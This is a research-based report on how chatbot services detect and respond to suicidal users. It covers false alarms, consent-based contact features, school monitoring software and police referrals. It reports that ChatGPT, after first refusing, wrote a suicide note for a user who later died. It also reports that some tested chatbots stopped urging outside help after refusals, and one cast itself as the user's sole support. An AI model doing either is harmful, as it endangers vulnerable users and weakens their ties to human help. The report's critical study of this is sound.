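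Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, found suicidal thoughts in 76% of emergency presentations to a Scottish psychiatric service, but two of the service's 3,045 patients died by suicide during that episode of care. Two deaths are too few for a good estimate of how well suicidal thoughts predict suicide, but the contrast shows why a service can't treat everyone who reports such thoughts as an emergency.

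#### Why a denial must not switch the monitor off

Many people with suicidal thoughts deny them. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports on a review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi. About half of the people who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the preceding week or month, as had 30% of those who attempted it. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* (Louzon, Bossarte and colleagues, 2016) reports that, among the US veterans studied who died by suicide, 71.6% had answered "not at all" to item 9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, on their most recent questionnaire. Some may have completed it long before they died.

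A person can also truthfully deny having suicidal thoughts and develop them soon afterward. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* describes interviews with 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of answering "not at all" to a question about such thoughts. Many said they had no suicidal thoughts when they answered. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several of these described it as unplanned. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of control over what happened next.

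Hayward and colleagues warn that an absence of suicidal thoughts does not assure safety. They attribute this to an "extremely low" negative predictive value, but that value must be high, since well over 99% of the patients without such thoughts survived the episode. The negative likelihood ratio is more informative. By McHugh's figures for settings outside psychiatry, a denial of suicidal thoughts multiplies the odds of later suicide by 78% / 96%, or about 0.81. In a population with 153 suicides per million people a year, the rate among those who deny such thoughts would be about 124 per million.

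The same reasoning applies to suicidal thoughts. The invented service's phrase list has a PPV of 13%, so if 100 users' messages match the list, we would expect 13 of those users to have suicidal thoughts. Suppose the service asks all 100 whether they do. Half of the 13 deny it, and 2% of the other 87 say yes, perhaps as a joke.

| Answer | Users with suicidal thoughts | Users without | Share with suicidal thoughts |
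|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6.5 | 1.7 | 79% |
| No | 6.5 | 85.3 | 7% |

A yes makes the trigger far more reliable, but a no still leaves a 7% chance, well above the 1% threshold for showing a helpline card, so the service should show the card after either answer and keep all its triggers running. After a no, it can reasonably wait a while before asking again, unless the user writes something new that calls for the question. If the user ignores the question, the service should record "not answered". The ASQ counts a refusal as positive, but a patient facing a nurse has to refuse deliberately, while a chatbot user may have just changed the subject.

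### Confiding in a chatbot and nobody else

Some people tell a chatbot what they won't tell anyone else. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report by NPR, describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She was seeing a therapist and living with her parents, who had arranged much of her care. According to her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, the therapist didn't know she was suicidal, and neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things were. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry.

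Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, so it did not need to infer her state. It advised her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and contact the 988 crisis line. It at first refused to write a suicide note for her but eventually wrote one. A monitor that checked only the user's messages and the chatbot's draft replies could have caught both the disclosure and the note.

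The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, thinks ChatGPT should have asked why Rottenberg wouldn't tell her therapist. Asking doesn't require a risk score, and the answer might have helped her tell someone. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in people and might still be alive. She may be right, but Rottenberg might also have told nobody, and one case can't show which outcome is more common.

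In an essay that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Reiley contrasts ChatGPT with human therapists, who have a duty to act when a patient is in danger. She asks whether a chatbot could make users complete a safety plan before it gives further advice. But people who know about such duties often hide their thoughts from therapists, and they could start hiding them from chatbots too.

In several studies, people feared the consequences of disclosure. When young people in *Non-disclosing youth* chose from a list of reasons for not telling a mental health professional, they most often chose doubt that it would stay confidential (25.9%). Patients in *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* worried that their doctor would contact relatives or have them detained. A woman in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist about her thoughts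 but not how close she was to acting on them, because she didn't want to be hospitalised.

People are drawn to chatbots partly because they don't seem to be talking to a person. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and found that 33% feared human judgement and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. Obegi's review includes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by telephone within a day. They may have felt better by then, but many probably found it easier to tell the app.

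Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had looked to AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others. The more serious a participant's condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. The users a strong response is meant for are therefore the most likely to avoid a service that uses it. Escalation could still benefit them, since people in crisis may reject help that they later value.

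A company could easily overlook this effect. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 users who make an explicit statement each week stop doing so after reading that the service may call a relative. The monitor still catches 90% of the statements people make, so its measured sensitivity doesn't change, but those 300 users no longer get even a helpline card. None of these studies measures how many people would stop making such statements. A company could look for a drop in explicit statements after announcing a new policy, though a drop could have other causes.

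The service should tell users in plain words, before they confide in it, who may read a conversation and whom the company may contact. Keeping the policy secret would be worse, because the first users to learn of it would feel betrayed and tell others. Participants in Varadarajan's survey ranked honesty above warmth in a chatbot.

### How Trusted Contact works

Advance consent meets part of this fear by letting the user decide who hears about a crisis. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which began rolling out in May 2026, is a prominent example. OpenAI describes these steps:

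1. An adult user names one other adult, who must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea), in the ChatGPT settings.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If the person declines, the user can choose somebody else.
3. When the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
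4. Trained reviewers look at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets an email, a text message or a notice in the app. It gives the general reason and a link to advice on difficult conversations, but no details or transcript.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. The warning in the third step is the best feature because the user learns what may happen and can make the call herself. It also gives her time to remove the contact, and OpenAI's announcement leaves open whether doing so would stop a notice already under review. Stopping the notice would respect her current wishes but not what she decided when she was calmer. A company should settle this in advance and explain it when the user signs up.

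Under this scheme, OpenAI's system and reviewers still have to judge whether a concern about the user is serious, and they may be wrong. By consenting, the user has accepted this possibility and chosen who would get the message.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures on enrolment or use. It has also published no outcomes, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the notices help. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a user could switch to an account with no contact, and that a declined invitation could cause distress. She called the feature a small step in the right direction and would rather see trained people join the conversation.

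Low enrolment is probably the scheme's main limitation. If 10% of the invented service's users enrolled, and users in crisis enrolled as often as others, the scheme would cover 150 of the 1,500 who make an explicit statement each week. If the classifier and reviewers together caught 72% of those cases, as in the earlier example, the scheme would send 108 notices a week. If users in crisis enrolled half as often as others, it would send 54.

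We might expect the lower figure because a user with nobody to trust can't enrol, and even Rottenberg, who had people close to her, hid the worst from them. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (Ghosh, Tack and colleagues, 2026) describes online discussions with 30 young adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Some didn't want loved ones to feel obliged to watch for warning signs, which is close to what a trusted contact agrees to do. Others had told a parent or friends and found it very helpful, so the option is worth offering even if most people decline it.

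### Agreements that cover more than a name

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states, while well, what treatment she would want or refuse in a later crisis. She can set conditions and rule things out, whereas users of ChatGPT's Trusted Contact choose the contact and OpenAI decides when to send a notice and what it contains. A directive also addresses clinicians who can examine the patient, which a chatbot company can't do.

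A monitor could still use conditions agreed with the user in advance. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, found that wanting to avoid hospital was the most prominent reason for hiding symptoms. It proposes that clinicians and patients agree before a crisis on when a hospital stay would be necessary, though this has not been tested.

Safety plans have more supporting evidence. A safety plan is a personal list of ways to cope, people to turn to and services to call, in the order the person would use them. Ghosh and colleagues cite research linking such plans to less suicidal behaviour among patients, though the evidence on deaths is limited. The invented service could let any user write a plan and keep it on her own device. When a trigger fires, the chatbot could offer to open the plan without sharing anything with anyone else.

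For users who want more, the service could ask whom to contact, after what kind of statement and with what message. A reviewer can check a condition such as "Contact my sister if I write that I intend to kill myself" against the user's words. The service should ask users to confirm these choices every few months, because they may have separated from a partner they chose as a contact. It should also let them remove a contact without notifying that person. A controlling partner could press a user to name him, and he would then learn from each notice when she was most vulnerable. People had a similar fear about Samaritans Radar.

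### Consent at work, at school and for minors

Consent means little when refusing has bad consequences. An employee whose manager asks her to enrol may worry that either refusing or enrolling will look like a sign of trouble. Clinicians interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* said that military-affiliated clients hid suicidal thoughts because they feared the consequences and other service members' judgement. Other workplaces differ from the military, but their employees also depend on people who could hold such a disclosure against them.

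The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is hard for an employer to show when the people consenting are its staff. Consent doesn't lift the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work or the Illinois rule on therapists. In the United States, a screening question that an employer requires could also count as a disability inquiry. If the invented service offers advance consent to employees, the employer shouldn't learn who enrolled, who declined or who set off a notice. Contacts should be people outside the management chain, and the rest of the product should work the same for employees who decline.

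Students are in a similar position when a school or college requires them to use the service. A teacher could be a good contact if the student chooses that teacher, but the school shouldn't make itself the default contact.

The evidence on asking minors about suicidal thoughts is fairly reassuring. Blades and colleagues found the larger fall in suicidal thoughts among adolescents, and National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports no link between repeated screening and harm in children aged 8 to 12. Telling somebody else is harder, because a parent can often consent on a child's behalf but can't make the child willing to confide. Trusted Contact is for adults only, and OpenAI's alerts to parents cover teenagers with linked accounts instead.

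For some teenagers, a parent is the wrong person to notify. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* had turned to a chatbot because they were not out to their family and lived in a homophobic area. Notifying their parents could have outed them. Letting a minor name another adult would help in such cases, but the service can't easily check whether that adult is safe, and an abuser might volunteer for the role. A school counsellor or a youth helpline would be a safer choice.

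## The harm of false alarms and the choice of response

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on the response. A user who only meant that she was tired can ignore a helpline card but not a police officer at her door. A service can reduce the harm by improving its triggers or by choosing a gentler response to the same triggers. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most intrusive.

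| Response | What it may achieve | What a false alarm costs the user | Trigger it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tone | The user feels heard and keeps talking | A stilted or distant reply | Any hint of distress |
| Helpline card | The user learns whom to contact | Annoyance, or a sense of dismissal if the card keeps appearing | A weak trigger, such as a phrase list |
| Withheld detail | The chatbot supplies nothing dangerous | Part of an answer | A rule on replies that applies to everyone |
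| Direct question | The user explains what she meant | An awkward moment | A weak trigger |
| Live handover | A trained person helps at once | An interruption and a loss of privacy | A weak trigger if the user may decline, otherwise a clear statement |
| Notice to family or school | Somebody nearby can help | Exposure to a person who may react badly | A clear statement that a person has reviewed, and an adult's advance consent |
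| Police visit | Help may arrive in time | Fear, and possibly arrest or a forced hospital stay | A specific statement of immediate danger that a person has checked in context |

### Changed replies, helpline cards and withheld detail

Even a change of tone can do some harm. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They asked about refusals, including replies that steer the conversation elsewhere. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to neutral. Across both groups, participants rated the short-term effects worse than the long-term ones. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

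The interviews explain some of the low ratings. One man mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and when the chatbot told him to see a doctor, he began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said. A false alarm can therefore make a user less candid, which weakens every trigger that depends on what users write. A woman preferred blunt refusals to smooth changes of subject because she could at least tell what had happened. One professional warned that a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

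*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that scripted refusals can leave distressed users isolated and so increase the danger the refusals were meant to reduce. Its evidence comes from users' descriptions, which show that such reactions occur but not how often.

Reactions to helpline referrals depended partly on whether people could use the help. One man who had been angry at the time later decided ChatGPT was right to send him for help, noting that he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre. Others found the referrals patronising. A disabled woman said suggestions such as taking a walk outside could make her distress worse.

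*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* found that none of its 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after talking to a chatbot in a crisis, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and finally went to sleep. But 20% of respondents later sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, so many of them may not have needed a helpline. All had chosen to use AI in a crisis, so they may also have been unusually reluctant to call one.

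Low uptake reduces the average benefit of a helpline card, and repetition adds to its harm. Suppose the card does an average of ten units of good to a user who needs it, instead of the 100 assumed earlier, and one unit of harm to a user who doesn't. By the earlier threshold formula, its trigger must be right at least 9% of the time. The invented service's phrase list is right 13% of the time, so it still meets the threshold. If the tenth card in a conversation does five units of harm instead of one, the threshold rises to 33% and the list no longer meets it. The service should therefore show the card readily the first time but require stronger evidence to show it again.

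Withholding dangerous detail has a clearer purpose. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave information about lethal means to a user who had hinted at suicidal thoughts. A rule against including such information in replies could have blocked that answer whatever the user intended. The wording of the refusal still matters. When the companion app Replika told one of Tang's interviewees that it was still learning to talk about the topic, she liked the message because it did not blame her. A service that has deliberately blocked a topic shouldn't claim to be learning about it, but it can truthfully say that it withholds such details from everyone.

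### What chatbots do after a user declines help

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user refuses a referral. It used 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. A third opened with a wish to be dead, a third with thoughts of killing oneself and a third with an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times. After the tenth refusal, or as soon as a reply contained no recommendation, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

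Across the 17 chatbots, the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, nearly always by naming a specific service. After that, the chatbots differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The table shows six of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations recommending help again after the change of subject | Replies after the change of subject that asked about safety |
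|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 99% | 55% | 54% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98% | 34% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% | 23% |

The number of times a user can refuse help before a chatbot stops recommending it is a poor measure of how well the chatbot looks after the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped immediately, but it always asked about safety and usually recommended help again later. The count also ends at the first reply without a recommendation, so a chatbot that pauses for one turn gets the same score as one that never recommends help again.

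More worryingly, the chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" and no longer mentioned outside help. That reply may comfort a user who confides in nobody else, but it may also give her less reason to tell a person.

Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged a refusing user to seek outside help asked what stood in the way. The chatbots differed in how often they advised the user to keep away from means of self-harm, a step that requires no outside help. OpenAI's models did so in 65% to 97% of their replies to refusals, and Google's in 4% to 6%.

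Severity made less difference than it probably should. On average, the chatbots kept recommending help through 3.0 refusals when the user had expressed a wish to be dead and 4.3 when the user had stated an intention to act. After the change of subject, they recommended help again 68% of the time if the user had stated an intention, compared with 40% if the user had expressed a wish to be dead. Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five chatbots, and the newer version of each stopped recommending help sooner.

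No real users took part, so the experiment can't show which behaviour leads more people to get help. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that companies add to their products. The invented service could reasonably ask once what puts the user off calling, then suggest something that fits the answer, such as a text line or a friend. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* recommends similar "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user decide whom to contact and what to say. The service could recommend help again whenever the user writes something new that suggests danger, rather than after every message.

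### A low-cost programme that was followed by more self-harm

A company might be tempted to go beyond a card and send every flagged user a short course in coping skills. The course would cost little and seem harmless. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, report a large trial that gives reason for caution. (Gregory Simon, who led it, also led the work on the prediction models described earlier.)

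Simon and colleagues ran a trial with 18,882 outpatients at four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. They randomly assigned the patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus the offer of one of two programmes. Care management consisted of regular outreach to assess risk and arrange follow-up. Skills training taught four techniques, including mindfulness and paced breathing, from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have trouble managing strong emotions. A coach sent reminders. Both programmes lasted up to a year and ran mainly through online messages.

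According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, researchers did not ask patients to volunteer before randomly assigning them. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a programme to everyone who met the criteria, which is close to what a chatbot company would do.

| Group | Patients analysed | Patients who harmed themselves within 18 months | Hazard ratio compared with usual care (97.5% interval) |
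|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | n/a |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |

A hazard ratio above 1 means more self-harm. Care management made no clear difference, but offering skills training increased the number of patients who harmed themselves by about seven in every thousand. The counts include 45 deaths across the three groups.

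The size of the increase is uncertain because the interval starts just above 1. For severe self-harm alone, the ratio was 1.34, but its interval included 1. It is also unclear how the programme could have done harm when only 39% of the patients who were offered it actively took part. Messages from a coach might have led more patients to seek treatment after harming themselves, which would have added cases to the records. But care management also involved outreach, and it showed no similar rise.

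Simon and colleagues conclude that health systems should not adopt either programme. They add that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (Psychiatric News, 2022). The US Suicide Prevention Resource Center notes in *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* that all the patients had access to specialist care, so the results might differ for people without it. Many chatbot users lack this access, and a skills course might help them more, or its failures might be more dangerous for them.

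These patients were not false alarms, because they had said they often thought about suicide. If a response harms people who have the problem it is meant to treat, a more accurate trigger only directs the harmful response to those people more efficiently. The invented service should therefore compare any automatic programme with the normal reply in a trial before offering the programme widely. The safety plans and follow-up calls in Ross's cost analysis at least had trial evidence to support them.

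### Asking a question or offering a person

A direct question is a good response to a weak trigger. It can clarify a vague remark, and the studies described in the previous section found no significant harm from asking about suicide. Some of Tang's interviewees wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before refusing. One professional said her concern rises as a client reports a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts. A service can likewise escalate its response based on the user's answers instead of a risk score.

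In a live handover, a trained person joins or takes over the conversation. There is some indirect evidence that this helps. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites research showing that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for the people who use them, and Cerebral's specialists usually handled alerts within a minute of receiving them. But many people confide in a chatbot because no human is there. If a stranger joins the conversation, the user learns that somebody can read it and may leave.

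The service can avoid much of this harm by asking the user whether she would like to talk to a person. If the alarm is false, she loses only the time it takes to decline, so even a weak trigger is enough to justify asking. Staffing then becomes the main limit. At 99% specificity, the invented service gets about 11,335 alerts a week. If a tenth of those users accepted a half-hour conversation, the service would need about 567 staff hours a week, or 19 people who each spend 30 hours a week in conversations.

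### Hospital stays against a patient's will

Calling the police can lead to involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation. Its effects are hard to measure because doctors try to hold the patients in most danger. If those patients do badly afterwards, the cause could be the hospital stay or the illness that led to it. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) separated the two in *A Danger to Self and Others* by using differences between doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

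When someone arrives at an emergency department for an evaluation, the next free physician takes the case, so the choice of physician within a given hospital and shift is close to random. Physicians near the lenient end hospitalise 64% of the people they evaluate, compared with 93% for those near the strict end.

Suppose a lenient physician and a strict one each evaluate 1,000 similar patients. The strict physician hospitalises 290 more. If the strict physician's patients do worse afterwards, the extra hospital stays are the likely cause, because the two groups were otherwise alike. Economists call this comparison an instrumental-variable design. It measures the effect on borderline patients, whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that such patients made up about 43% of the 16,630 first-time cases from 2014 to 2023 that they studied.

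| Outcome for borderline patients within three months | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

In the example, about three more of the strict physician's thousand patients would die, and seven or eight more would be charged with violence. A plain comparison of hospitalised and released patients found no significant difference, so without this method researchers would have missed the harm to borderline patients.

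The method assumes that the physician affects later outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise. This is plausible because other doctors treat the patient on the ward and a court decides whether to extend the stay. Emanuel and colleagues also checked that patients' age, sex and other recorded traits did not predict which kind of physician they saw.

Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. Patients hospitalised in borderline cases earned $1,128 less in the following quarter, a drop of about 19%. Among those who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points. Hospitalisation did not significantly increase outpatient care or improve medication use.

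The findings don't apply to people whom every physician would hospitalise, and a hospital stay may save their lives. Allegheny County hospitalises 78% of the people it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those elsewhere. Emanuel and colleagues, replying to a critic in Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), agree that effects probably vary between places and say they have too little data to compare subgroups.

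The borderline patients matter most in designing a monitor. If a company can't tell from a user's messages how much danger she is in, a physician may find the decision difficult too. A company that reports every doubtful case would probably send many such people for evaluation. If the Allegheny estimates applied to them, every 100 extra hospital stays would lead to about one extra death by suicide or overdose within three months.

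### Police visits

Emanuel and colleagues also studied the step before the hospital in the same county. When a relative or friend reports that somebody is dangerous, an official decides whether to approve an evaluation. If the official approves it, the police take the person to hospital. Some officials approved 73% of calls and others 95%, so the researchers could compare them as they had compared physicians. They found no significant effect of an evaluation on later deaths or charges for violence. But the estimates were very imprecise and leaned towards harm, so the result doesn't establish that these evaluations are safe.

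Tang and colleagues cite US news reports of families who called for mental health assistance and got a harmful police response. They say this has particularly affected marginalised communities. The reports show how serious the harm can be, but they can't be used to estimate how often police visits cause it.

Fear of the police can also affect people the police never visit. The woman in Tang's study who disliked being told to go for a walk also avoided the 988 crisis line, because she feared a welfare check and the line had once checked her location. A service that often calls the police could therefore make its own helpline card less useful.

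The earlier example, with about 34 unneeded police visits for each needed one, assumed that a needed visit does five times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. If many visits end in hospital stays for borderline patients, even that ratio may be too high.

### Alerts in schools

US schools can act on an alert immediately, and thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle to read what students write on school accounts and devices. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that Gaggle made 408 detections and sent 188 alerts, nine of them urgent, in the first few weeks after Lawrence, Kansas, began using it in November 2023. The district's old keyword filter, which was still running, made 546,572 detections in the same period.

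Gaggle was far more selective than the old filter, but its alerts still overwhelmed the staff. The district had not trained its mental health teams, so some staff had no idea what the alerts were. Alerts arrived outside working hours, and one led to a brief lockdown over a threat that turned out not to exist. State law required parental consent for a mental health evaluation, so the teams could do little about an alert for suicidal thoughts until they had spoken to a parent. The superintendent apologised to staff but said he believed that some alerts had saved students' lives.

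For the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed ten months of the district's records. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 false alarms came from homework. One student's edits to a friend's college essay set off an alert because the essay contained the words "mental health".

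A little over a third of the alerts therefore concerned something that officials considered real. This PPV is higher than any of the pooled results for suicide models in Spittal's review, although a school "issue" is a much broader category than a suicide. A PPV at this level would be good enough to justify a private conversation with a counsellor. But when Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in photography students' work, it deleted their files and the school called the students to the principal's office.

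Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, claiming that its monitoring violates their right to free speech and is an illegal search. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), they also allege that the monitoring software, Gaggle, often intercepted students' requests for help before they reached a teacher, counsellor or parent. If so, the software sometimes delayed the help it was meant to provide. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213* (2025) includes a Washington Post report that students stop to ask one another, "Will this get Gaggled?"

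The case was still going on at the end of September 2026. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for violating the state's open-records law. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026) says the judge found that the district had not acted in good faith. The ruling did not address whether the monitoring is constitutional.

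#### Arrests and forced examinations

The worst outcomes Lurye describes occurred when an alert reached the police. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her complexion in an online chat and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

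The software did find a message that mentioned killing, a group of people and a day. The girl's mother said the context showed that it was a joke. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little room for a milder response. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

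In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation followed, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in serious danger, but the count doesn't show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. The Allegheny study included only adults, so it can't show whether these children came to more harm than they would have without hospitalisation.

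#### What the schools reply

School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member defended the trade-off as serving the greater good. Some schools also argue that even a false alarm can lead to a useful conversation. That is plausible if a counsellor the student trusts asks how she is, but much less so if the principal demands that she explain her photographs.

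The research organisation RAND has found little evidence on whether such software helps or harms students. Lurye notes that companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders learn them only if a school keeps its own count. The Lawrence figures are valuable for that reason, but they are counts of alerts and do not show how many students the alerts helped or harmed. A district could learn more by recording what staff did after each alert and asking students later whether it helped.

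### Matching the response to the trigger

An intrusive response needs a trigger that is strong and specific. A strong trigger means the person probably needs that response. A specific one indicates what may happen, to whom and when, so that responders know what to do. The Tennessee joke named a target and a day, but it was weak evidence of danger once someone read the messages around it. A trigger based on words alone should therefore never lead directly to police involvement.

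On the invented service, the message "I wonder about death lately" would justify showing a helpline card and asking a gentle question. If the user then wrote that she intended to kill herself on Friday, the chatbot could ask whether she was safe now, offer to connect her with a trained person and start the process of notifying a contact she had chosen in advance. A typed threat against someone else needs the same care, and a person should read the whole conversation before the company tells anyone outside it.

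The service can offer some help to everyone without deciding who is at risk. It can keep a small helpline link on the screen, let any user write a safety plan and leave dangerous detail out of every reply. Users who hide their thoughts then get the same help as those who reveal them. A new feature for all users still needs testing, since the skills course in Simon's trial also looked harmless.

The girl in Tennessee eventually found something like this at the alternative school. Her mother told Lurye that teachers there let all the children talk every day about their feelings and frustrations, without judging them.

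## Human review and the decision to tell someone else

Once a company has told a parent or the police about a user, it can't undo the disclosure the way it can remove a helpline card. OpenAI and Meta therefore have a person read a flagged conversation before they notify a parent, and OpenAI does the same before it calls the police. The reviewer has to decide from the text alone, usually without asking the user anything.

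Human review removes only some of the legal limits on inferring a user's state. The EU's ban on emotion recognition and the Illinois rule on therapists restrict AI, so a person may draw a conclusion that software may not. But the GDPR and Washington's health-data act apply whether a person or software draws the conclusion, so a reviewer's note that a user "seems suicidal" is health data too. Reviewers, like the software, therefore need criteria about what the user wrote.

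### The account in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, Van Dort recounts that the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees reviewed them.

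O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for AI. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. They found a violation and closed the account in June 2025. But they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, so OpenAI did not contact the police until after the shooting.

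Banning a user without reporting them isn't contradictory, because the ban depended on what the user had written and the referral on what they might do. But the ban gave other people little protection. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the suspect had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary doesn't say when the suspect used it or what it contained, so it's unclear whether it held a clearer warning.

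In this case the monitor fired and people read the result, so the outcome must be due to the criteria or how the reviewers applied them, rather than a weak classifier or a backlog. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police.

### What the looser criteria gain and lose

Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes OpenAI's earlier rule, which let reviewers report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. O'Leary writes in a letter that OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This implies that reviewers used to look for those three things. O'Leary writes that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

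Reviewers who disagree about whether a user mentioned a target, means or timing can check the conversation. If the user named no target and the reviewers still think an attack may be close, they are relying on a judgement about the person, and the text can't settle a disagreement about it. OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, which should improve that judgement, but reviewers still can't check it against the text.

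The flexible criteria will catch some people the old ones missed, because people who plan violence don't always describe the plan to a chatbot. They will also catch more people who are angry, obsessed with past attacks or writing something grim. Suppose ten users of the invented service plan serious violence in a year, and the two sets of criteria give these results.

| Per year | Strict criteria | Flexible criteria | Added by the change |
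|---|---|---|---|
| Users referred to the police | 8 | 60 | 52 |
| Referred users who were planning violence | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Referred users who were not | 4 | 53 | 49 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 50% | 12% | 6% |

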